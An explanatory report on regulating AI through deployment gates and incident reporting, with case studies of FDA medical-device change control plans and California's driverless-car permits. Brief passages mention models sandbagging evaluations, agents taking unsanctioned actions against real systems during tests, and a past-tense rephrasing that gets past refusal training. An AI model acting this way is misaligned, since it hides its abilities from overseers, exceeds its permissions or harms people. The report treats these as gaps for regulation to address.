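# Regulating AI systems by deployment gating and incident reporting

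## What deployment gates and incident reports are, and why changing systems strain them

A deployment gate is a legal or agreed condition that a developer must meet before it releases an AI system or puts it to use. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a system caused harm, or came close to it. Together they give governments a point of control before people use a system and another after something goes wrong. Both are older than AI, and many AI rules borrow from the regulation of medical devices and cars. AI systems strain both instruments because they keep changing. A toaster stays the same after it passes a safety test, but within a few months an AI system may have a new version of its model, a connection to the user's email, and users who have found ways to make it do things its testers never tried.

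The choice between requiring permission first and correcting problems later is old. A 1983 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, called these "screening" and "standard setting". Under screening, a company seeks federal permission before it starts, as a drug maker does with the Food and Drug Administration. Under standard setting, the company operates until officials tell it how to do better, which is how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates workplaces. According to the essay, governments screen new hazards and set standards for old ones. An AI system that changes in use is partly a new hazard and partly an old one.

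### The kinds of gate

Gates differ mainly in whom the developer has to convince. Under notification, the least strict kind, the developer tells an authority what it is about to offer and can go ahead without convincing anyone. The Malta Communications Authority's *Telecoms Authorisations & Licensing* describes a market that works partly this way. A company that wants to sell commercial communications services notifies the regulator and comes under a general authorisation, while radio spectrum has a separate licensing procedure. Notification gives the authority a register of active companies but no evidence that their products are safe.

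The developer's own declaration is stricter. The developer checks its product against a set of requirements and states in writing that the product meets them. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write that a declaration is generally enough when a faulty product would do little damage, when the penalties for selling one are suitable, or when there is a good way to take bad products off the market. So trust in a declaration often depends on what happens after release.

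With outside certification, a body independent of both maker and user examines the evidence and issues a certificate. American radio transmitters go through a gate like this. Private certification bodies assess the devices, and the Federal Communications Commission approves the bodies. Declarations and certificates are both forms of conformity assessment, the general name for a check that a product meets legal requirements, which either the maker or an accredited outside body may carry out. (Accreditation means that somebody has checked the checker.)

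Approval is the strictest gate because deployment requires a public authority's permission. Some proposals would apply it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the heads of OpenAI and the research organisation RAND told the US Senate that they favoured licensing.

A strict gate can still test the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard meant to ensure electrical safety. If the standard covers only the cord, a pot with a dangerous heating element passes. The equivalent for AI would be testing only what a chatbot writes when the product can also make payments.

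### Controls after release

An authority can also approve a system's release with conditions. It may limit the system to certain users, places or tasks, or require a person to supervise it. A common condition is post-market monitoring, which requires the maker to collect and study data on how the released system performs. In *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides on conformity assessment, Merkel (2021) explains the need for continued checks by asking, "What about assurances next week?" To address this for radio transmitters, certifiers must obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace and check them again.

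Incident reporting starts from an event defined in law. The law also states who must report it, to whom and how fast. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), other industries usually require businesses to report and let users and the public report voluntarily. Some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to make people more willing to send them.

The definition of an incident is less settled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event", whereas the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires that harm took place. The choice of definition determines whether near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are reported. *Designing escalation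 criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that aviation authorities must investigate near misses, under a principle of not assigning blame. AI law mostly lacks an equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no duty to report near misses in the European Union or nineteen other jurisdictions outside the United States and China. However, a wider duty would mean more reports for companies to write and for officials to read.

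Reports matter only if someone can act on them. Suspension stops a system's use while the maker or the authority investigates. Recall withdraws a product or obliges the maker to repair it. The European Commission has been able to restrict access to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). When a model runs on its maker's servers, the maker can withdraw it by switching it off. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that make it work), and the maker cannot take the copies back. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and Chinese, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026).

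### What a regulator can learn from each

At a gate, the regulator relies on tests done before the system is used. A gate can prevent harm to the first user, which an incident report cannot, but the regulator knows only about the failures that testers thought to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behaviour. One cause is that some models have performed worse in experiments designed to test them than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that pre-release tests cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical surroundings.

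An incident report provides evidence from real use, but it comes only after harm or near harm, and only if somebody notices the event, connects it to the AI system and reports it. Those steps often fail. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of harm may be scattered among the developer, the cloud provider and the companies that build products on the model, so none of them sees all the evidence. Automated monitoring only partly solves this. In one analysis they cite, of incidents in generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors raised 38.3% of the cases.

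Report counts also mislead without data on use. Ten reports about a system with a thousand users are more worrying than a hundred about a system with ten million. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that data on use and failures can be lost if nobody collects it from the start, which is a good argument for making its collection a condition of release.

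Some harm occurs before release, when neither a release gate nor a duty to report failures of released products applies. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools, took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests by their developers or evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

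### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two instruments interact. Suppose developers want to release 100 systems, 2 of them dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. Each dangerous system in use causes one injury a week. Withdrawing a dangerous system takes 26 weeks without incident reporting and 3 weeks with it.

Expected injuries equal the number of dangerous systems released, times one injury per system per week, times the weeks until withdrawal. The gate cuts the number of dangerous systems released from 2 to an average of 0.4, and reporting cuts the time until withdrawal from 26 weeks to 3.

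| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting | 2 × 26 = 52 | 0.4 × 26 = 10.4 |
| Reporting | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The gate also stops safe systems, which the table does not show. On average, it stops 4.9 of the 98 safe systems (5%), along with 1.6 dangerous ones. Because dangerous systems are rare, about three in four of the systems it stops are harmless, even though the test is fairly accurate. How much that matters depends on what the safe systems would have done. Delaying a photo filter does little harm, but delaying a tool for finding tumours might lead to deaths.

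Reporting alone results in fewer injuries here than the gate alone (6 against 10.4). But if withdrawal with reporting took longer than 5.2 weeks, a fifth of the original 26, the gate alone would result in fewer.

The example's most important assumption is that harm is gradual and reversible. One injury a week gives people something to notice and report while most of the harm is still avoidable. If instead each dangerous system ran harmlessly for two weeks and then caused 26 injuries in one afternoon, reporting alone would leave the total at 52, because each system would have done all its harm before anyone reported it. The gate alone would still reduce the total to 10.4. Adding reporting to the gate would prevent no further injuries, unless there were near misses in those two weeks and someone was required to report them. The example also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, which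 would be false for a model that people have already downloaded.

The other large assumption is that systems do not change after the test. Suppose an update makes one safe system dangerous, and no gate applies to updates. The system's test result was correct at the time but is now out of date. The change adds 26 injuries under the gate alone, raising the total from 10.4 to 36.4, but only 3 under the gate and reporting together, raising the total from 1.2 to 4.2.

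### Five ways a cleared system changes

The most obvious change is an update by the maker. A company might replace the model behind a customer-service chatbot to make it faster, and find that the new version promises refunds that the old one refused. Because the maker knows about the update, the law can require the system to pass the deployment gate again, but it is hard to decide which updates should require this. Laws commonly require it for a substantial modification, a change large enough that the law treats the system as new.

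Other people can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune an open-weight model on its old case files and unintentionally weaken the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that hosts it may survive. The original maker may never learn of the change. In the European Union, the firm would take on a provider's legal duties only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI law. Few would reach that threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the computation used in the main training run. Apart from a small robotics model,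 the largest case they knew of took up to about 14%.

A model can gain new tools while its parameters stay the same. An assistant that could only draft emails becomes a different product once it can send them, browse the web and run programs. Ansari argues that such an agent's ability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. Extra computation during use has a similar effect, because a model that makes many attempts or reasons at greater length can solve problems that it fails to solve in one quick attempt.

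Sometimes the model stays the same and only a setting changes. For example, a hospital using a model that flags at-risk patients may lower the score that triggers an alert so that it misses fewer cases. According to *RISED* (2026), such retuning is routine and can substantially change which patients the model flags. The maker's test results then no longer exactly describe the system the hospital is using.

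Finally, users may discover an ability that the tests missed. Researchers have found, for example, that a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply when the user rephrases it in the past tense (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The system has not been modified, so a rule that sends modified systems back through the gate does not apply. The authority will learn of the ability only through monitoring, outside research or a report.

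### Training computation as a legal threshold

Lawmakers regulating general-purpose models must first decide which models a law covers, preferably before anyone knows what those models can do. Several laws use training computation, or "compute", which is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion of these operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and about 53,000 of them would perform 10²⁵.

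The European Union uses two thresholds. Under European Commission guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if it exceeds 10²³ operations and can generate language or certain kinds of media. The law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶, and California uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

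This measure is practical. More training computation has tended to produce more capable models, a fairly regular relationship that researchers call scaling laws. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and that a high threshold spares small companies, since computation costs money. They recommend using it as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then testing those models to decide which safeguards are necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and opposes using computation to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

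That modest role looks right, because a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, it catches more models every year. In a count running to about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Second, developers learn to get more capability from less computation. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation, and OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training.

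The figures are also hard for outsiders to check. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers training computation from benchmark scores, and in its own checks those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical method in the existing regimes to verify what developers report.

The larger problem for systems that change is that most changes barely affect the official count of training computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU's threshold, while its official count hardly changed. Further training by the maker or by others usually adds little to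 the count, and new tools, a new setting or a newly discovered ability add nothing.

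## Medical devices in the United States: approving planned changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI products based on their intended use and how badly they could hurt a patient, not on how much computation was used to train them. Companies need FDA's authorization before they can sell most AI devices. In its application, a company can also describe future changes to the device and the tests that each change must pass. If FDA accepts this predetermined change control plan, the company can later make those changes without applying again. Some proposals to license frontier models are based on FDA review, so its record matters outside medicine too.

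### Three routes to market

FDA sorts devices into three classes, with the riskiest in class III. Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk (FDA order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, Federal Register, 2026). It stays there, and needs the strictest review, unless FDA moves it. Nearly all AI software is newer than 1976, so its makers usually try to get it out of class III.

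The usual route to market is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The evidence is therefore a comparison. For software that reads scans, it might be a test on stored images with known answers. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that the 510(k) route does not require a prospective study, which enrols patients first and then follows what happens to them.

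De Novo classification is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but does not need class III treatment. The company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. FDA then writes "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device. Competitors can later use the easier 510(k) route, with the first device as their predicate.

Premarket approval is for devices that remain in class III. The company must give FDA scientific evidence that provides reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and FDA must deny approval if the company's manufacturing methods break FDA's quality rules. All three routes are approval gates, although FDA uses the word "approval" only for this one.

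IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, broke down the 1,614 entries on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026:

| Route | What the company must show | AI devices listed |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of device | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a class III device | 21 (1.3%) |

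The total was 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

The clinical evidence for these devices is often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, while the public documents for another quarter stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% involved randomised trials. The 2026 article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* adds that gaps in evidence can carry over from one device to the next, because a new device needs only to match an earlier one, called a predicate, which may itself have had little testing.

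### What a change control plan contains

Without an approved plan for changes, the maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The rule for class III devices is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. A company that retrains its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for permission.

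Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. Under that section, a change to a device needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended after a change. The section covers all devices, with or without AI.

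FDA set out what it wants from AI companies in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition is now the final guidance and keeps the three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another way to satisfy the law.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the company expects afterwards. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the company can test. These may include retraining on more data of the same type or supporting a new brand of scanner. The company also says how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for devices that update automatically, but suggests that companies limit how far such updates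 can go.

The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update for each change. The company must commit to pass marks before it sees any results. FDA also wants test data that was not used in training, generally from different hospitals. A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners, so testing it on images from the same scanners can make it look more accurate than it is.

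The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests would detect the risks. For example, retraining a tumour detector to raise fewer false alarms might cause it to miss more tumours, so the protocol would have to include tests for both kinds of error.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If FDA finds problems with the plan that the company cannot fix, it may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. After authorisation, the company runs the agreed tests on each update. If the update passes, the company releases it, revises the labelling and keeps the records. FDA does not review the results before release.

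FDA approves the first release, but the company itself checks later updates against criteria that FDA has approved in advance. This second step is closer to a manufacturer's declaration. The penalties for departing from the plan are serious, at least on paper. The device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order against the company.

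How far a device's performance can fall over several updates depends on which version each update is compared with. Suppose a plan allows an update to lower a device's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) by up to 2 percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would lower sensitivity from 90% to 82.5% without failing a test. In one of FDA's examples, the company instead compares the new version with the original device. The second update would then fail, because the total loss would be 3 points.

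In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to make this kind of check automatically. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system sends an update to clinicians for review if the retrained model's sensitivity is below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the original model's. In one trial, they contaminated the training data with data from another hospital. The retrained model's sensitivity was 0.702, which was above the fixed minimum but 0.021 below the original model's, so the system sent the update for review. The thresholds were illustrative, and FDA leaves companies to propose their own.

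Section 515C contains a similar safeguard for competitors' devices. A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, updates that one company tested itself could lower the standard for other companies' devices.

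### What still needs a new submission

Before a company relies on its plan, it must check that the plan lists the change and that it followed the protocol. If it fails either check, it will probably have to apply again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reads the August 2025 guidance the same way, and adds that an update that misses the plan's acceptance criteria also needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

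FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan covers and which need a new submission. In one, software analyses photographs of skin lesions to help doctors diagnose them, and its plan allows the maker to add phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The maker can add two new phones after testing them. It needs a new submission to use heat-sensing cameras, which the plan does not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients, which creates risks that the plan does not address.

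In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard to judge the results. The plan did not include that method, so the maker must go back to FDA.

The most interesting example for AI in general is a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when someone's condition becomes unstable. The maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity stays the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it starts. The maker wants to advertise this ability, but FDA would require a new submission because nobody planned or tested for it.

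That is a sensible result, though it depends on the maker noticing the ability and wanting to claim it. Both are likely with a narrow device like the monitor, which has a few inputs and one alarm and is bought by a hospital for a stated purpose. But a general-purpose model might gain a dozen abilities in one round of training, and its developer might not test for most of them.

The plan also binds only the company that holds it. It may allow versions adapted to individual hospitals if the company describes the local conditions that would justify them. But if a hospital changes an alert threshold on its own, the plan does not require anyone to test the result.

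### An authorised plan: Caption Health's heart software

Caption Health's software uses ultrasound images to estimate the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that indexes FDA files, an earlier version of the software already had 510(k) clearance, and the new version added a change control plan.

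The addition apparently made the software a new type of device. Caption Health filed a De Novo request on 28 September 2022, and FDA granted it on 24 February 2023, after 149 days (the statutory limit is 120). FDA's decision summary names the type "radiological machine learning based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan". Other makers of such software can now use the 510(k) route. FDA did not publish the classification as a regulation until June 2026.

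The regulation identifies three risks. The software might give a wrong measurement, an update made under the plan might make it less accurate, or users might misunderstand what an update had changed. To address these, FDA requires the maker to document the planned changes and how it will test them, and to assess the risks of each change. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. The labelling must say that the device has a plan, report current performance, describe situations in which the software may fail, and include a version history, so that a doctor who notices a change in readings can check whether the software changed.

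Testing of an earlier version shows why those details matter. The main measure was the root mean square deviation between the software's estimates and a reference method. This is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. According to Innolitics, the software met its target with the best available combination of ultrasound views and with one view of all four heart chambers, but missed it with either of two other views alone. A clinician who could obtain only one of those two views would not learn this from an overall result of "passed".

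A plan can cover retraining the software to improve those views, but probably not extending its use to children. FDA authorised the software for adults, and generally expects changes under a plan to stay within a device's authorised uses.

The company had also begun recalling version 1.2.0 of the software in May 2021, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021). FDA closed the recall on 31 January 2023, about three weeks before it authorised the version with the plan.

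Few companies have followed Caption Health. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025, found that most makers do not use change control plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". One likely reason is that writing a plan takes work at the start and helps only if the company later wants to make the changes it predicted.

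Regulators are still extending the use of advance approval for planned changes. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change plans for all medical devices. A forum of national device regulators agreed on principles for such plans in August 2026, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, and the EU's AI law has a similar rule for changes planned in advance.

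### Reporting harm after release

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain events to FDA. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, even when nobody was hurt. Rules that apply to AI do not usually require reports of such near misses.

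Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, but only 5 when they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Doctors, patients and others may report voluntarily. For some malfunctions, manufacturers can send grouped summaries instead of separate reports.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues searched it for AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Their dataset covered 823 devices and contained 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%.

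These numbers are weak evidence of which devices are dangerous. The two companies may have reported more diligently than others, and the database does not show how often people used each product. Some reports about the glucose monitor described user errors, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

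The labels can also be misleading. The dataset included two deaths, both of glucose monitor users, but in both reports the family member who called did not indicate that the device was to blame. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts.

None of the reports included the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

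### Why a slow decline in accuracy goes unreported

One of the main ways medical AI fails is by gradually losing accuracy. Even perfect reports could miss this, because the duty to report starts with an event, and a gradual loss may never produce one that anyone recognises.

Suppose software detects 90% of tumours when a hospital buys it. The hospital scans 1,000 people a month, of whom 10 have a tumour, so the software misses one a month on average. Then the hospital replaces its scanners and detection falls to 80%, so the software misses an average of two a month. That adds 12 missed tumours a year, but each one looks exactly like the misses the hospital expected from the start. A month with two or more misses would be only weak evidence that detection had fallen, because even at 90%, chance alone would produce that many in about one month in four.

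Babic and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. If software estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy, it may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives that estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong that no single patient's case would reveal.

They distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example when a model developed on younger men is used on older men. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same symptoms no longer indicate the same likelihood of disease. Neither counts as an adverse event under FDA's rules, so MAUDE has no place to record either.

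Hospitals and makers can look for such changes by comparing data from many patients. Afdideh and colleagues tested a statistical alarm on sepsis data from two hospitals, to see whether it could detect when a batch of patients came from the second hospital. With batches of 25 patients, it often failed to distinguish the two hospitals. With batches of 500, it detected the change every time and gave no false alarms. The alarm detects only covariate shift, so a model could become less accurate through concept drift without triggering it.

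FDA could require more monitoring of this kind. In its guidance on change control plans, it asks whether the maker plans to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why monitoring is unnecessary. It also asks how the maker would respond to worse results and whether it could return to an earlier version. These are good questions, but they apply only to the minority of devices with a change control plan, and the guidance is not binding. Babic and colleagues propose that all makers of AI devices send FDA a quarterly update on significant changes to training data and conditions of use. FDA could use these updates to decide when to look more closely, though a maker can report only the changes it knows about.

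### Were devices without clinical testing recalled more often?

Recalls are another way to check whether FDA's gate works. Two studies found that companies recall AI devices more often when the devices haven't been clinically tested, but the studies reached different conclusions about how much of the difference the lack of testing explains.

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

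The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies also had much higher odds. The study relied on public summaries to identify validated devices, and it left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls. Devices cleared after 2022 also had little time to fail.

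*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. Companies had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). They had also recalled 13 of the other 180 (7.2%), for which public documents did not show whether there was a clinical study.

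That is a threefold difference, but it shrank once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges around those estimates overlapped heavily. Devices with missing information had a 39% higher rate of recall than those with a study, but the uncertainty range extended from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

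Hardware may explain part of the gap between the studies, because a scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to its AI. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. They adjusted for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not.

But Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted too much, because their model included the problems that users and makers had reported for each device. If poor testing lets faults through, and those faults lead first to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports hides part of the harm from poor testing. The true effect could well lie between the two studies' estimates.

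Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company recalls a device only after someone finds a fault, so a device that nobody monitors may look safer than one whose maker checks it carefully. Still, the evidence is strong enough to justify more testing of the devices that FDA clears without a clinical study. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would let patients use a promising device while the company gathered the evidence, and would give the company a strong reason to finish.

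### Generative AI

FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist. Outsiders cannot easily check this because FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* does not yet mark devices that use language models. FDA says in the list that it plans to do so in a future update, and it encourages companies to mention such functions in their public summaries.

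FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting to generative AI devices. In a set of slides, FDA says that such devices may need De Novo classification because they may have no suitable predicate. It also says that it could impose special controls, such as a plan for monitoring performance after release.

A change control plan is harder to write for products that generate text. Caption Health's software produces a number, which testers can compare with an expert's number. A language model that drafts radiology reports can describe the same scan in thousands of acceptable or subtly wrong ways. The maker can test a sample of reports and set a maximum error rate, but it cannot list every output in advance. Someone must also decide how to weight errors, since a missed tumour should count for more than a misspelled name.

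A device maker could also have trouble if it builds its product on another company's model, because that company may replace the model on its own schedule. The device maker could promise to test each new version before using it, but it could not describe a change that its supplier had not yet designed. It might have to keep using an old version or go back to FDA.

FDA would therefore have to rely more on monitoring after release, but its reporting system is poorly suited to that. When a doctor signs an AI-generated report that contains a false sentence, the mistake will often look like the doctor's own.

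## Driverless cars in California: staged permits, crash reports and suspensions

A driverless-car company asks California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for permission to drive in certain places, at certain times and in certain conditions, much as a medical device company asks FDA to clear a product for a stated use. The driverless-car company earns its permission in stages. The federal government requires no such permission for vehicles. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with problems afterwards through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

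California has used its powers against two leading robotaxi companies. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, from operating on freeways without a human driver, even though Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### Three stages of permission

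California revised its rules in April 2026. A company must now test its cars with a safety driver, and then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply for a deployment permit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Testing permits last two years, while deployment permits have no end date.

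For cars, the requirement totals 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment, which provides weak evidence about injury risk. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.4 per 100,000. A car with three times that rate would still have about a one in three chance of completing its test miles without an injury crash.

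The permit therefore depends heavily on the safety case, which the 2026 rules made compulsory. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It must cover hardware and software failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, risks particular to machine learning, cybersecurity, and how the company runs its fleet. The California DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single safety standard exists for these systems, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. The company describes its evidence but does not have to hand over all of it. The DMV can consult outside experts and ask the company for more.

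Applicants also submit crash reports, records of hard braking and, for driverless cars, records of vehicles that got stuck. Testing companies no longer have to report every time a car stops driving itself, known as a "disengagement". They now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports gave little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers waited until the last moment.

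The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules never define the phrase. Officials therefore have room to judge a new technology, but companies will find it hard to know in advance how much evidence they will need.

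A robotaxi company needs permits from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies, before it can charge fares for driverless rides. The commission's programme is separate from the DMV's, and the DMV's 2026 rules do not change the commission's requirements.

### Limits on where and when a car may drive

A deployment permit covers an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the company designed the car to drive itself. These include the area, type of road, weather and time of day. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, the company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. It must also explain how a car will detect, for example, that fog has become too thick, and what the car will do next.

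Seven kinds of change require the company to amend its permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in heavy rain
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most cars, an amendment requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, and the company must wait for approval before making the change. The DMV measures speed increases from the speed on the approved permit, so a company with a 35 mph permit could go to 50 without an amendment but would need one to add another 15. This avoids a problem that can arise with medical devices, where several small changes may add up to a large one.

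The DMV can also tighten the limits by reducing the fleet, area or hours, excluding certain roads or weather, or requiring a person in each car. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction applies in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company must show that it has dealt with the problem.

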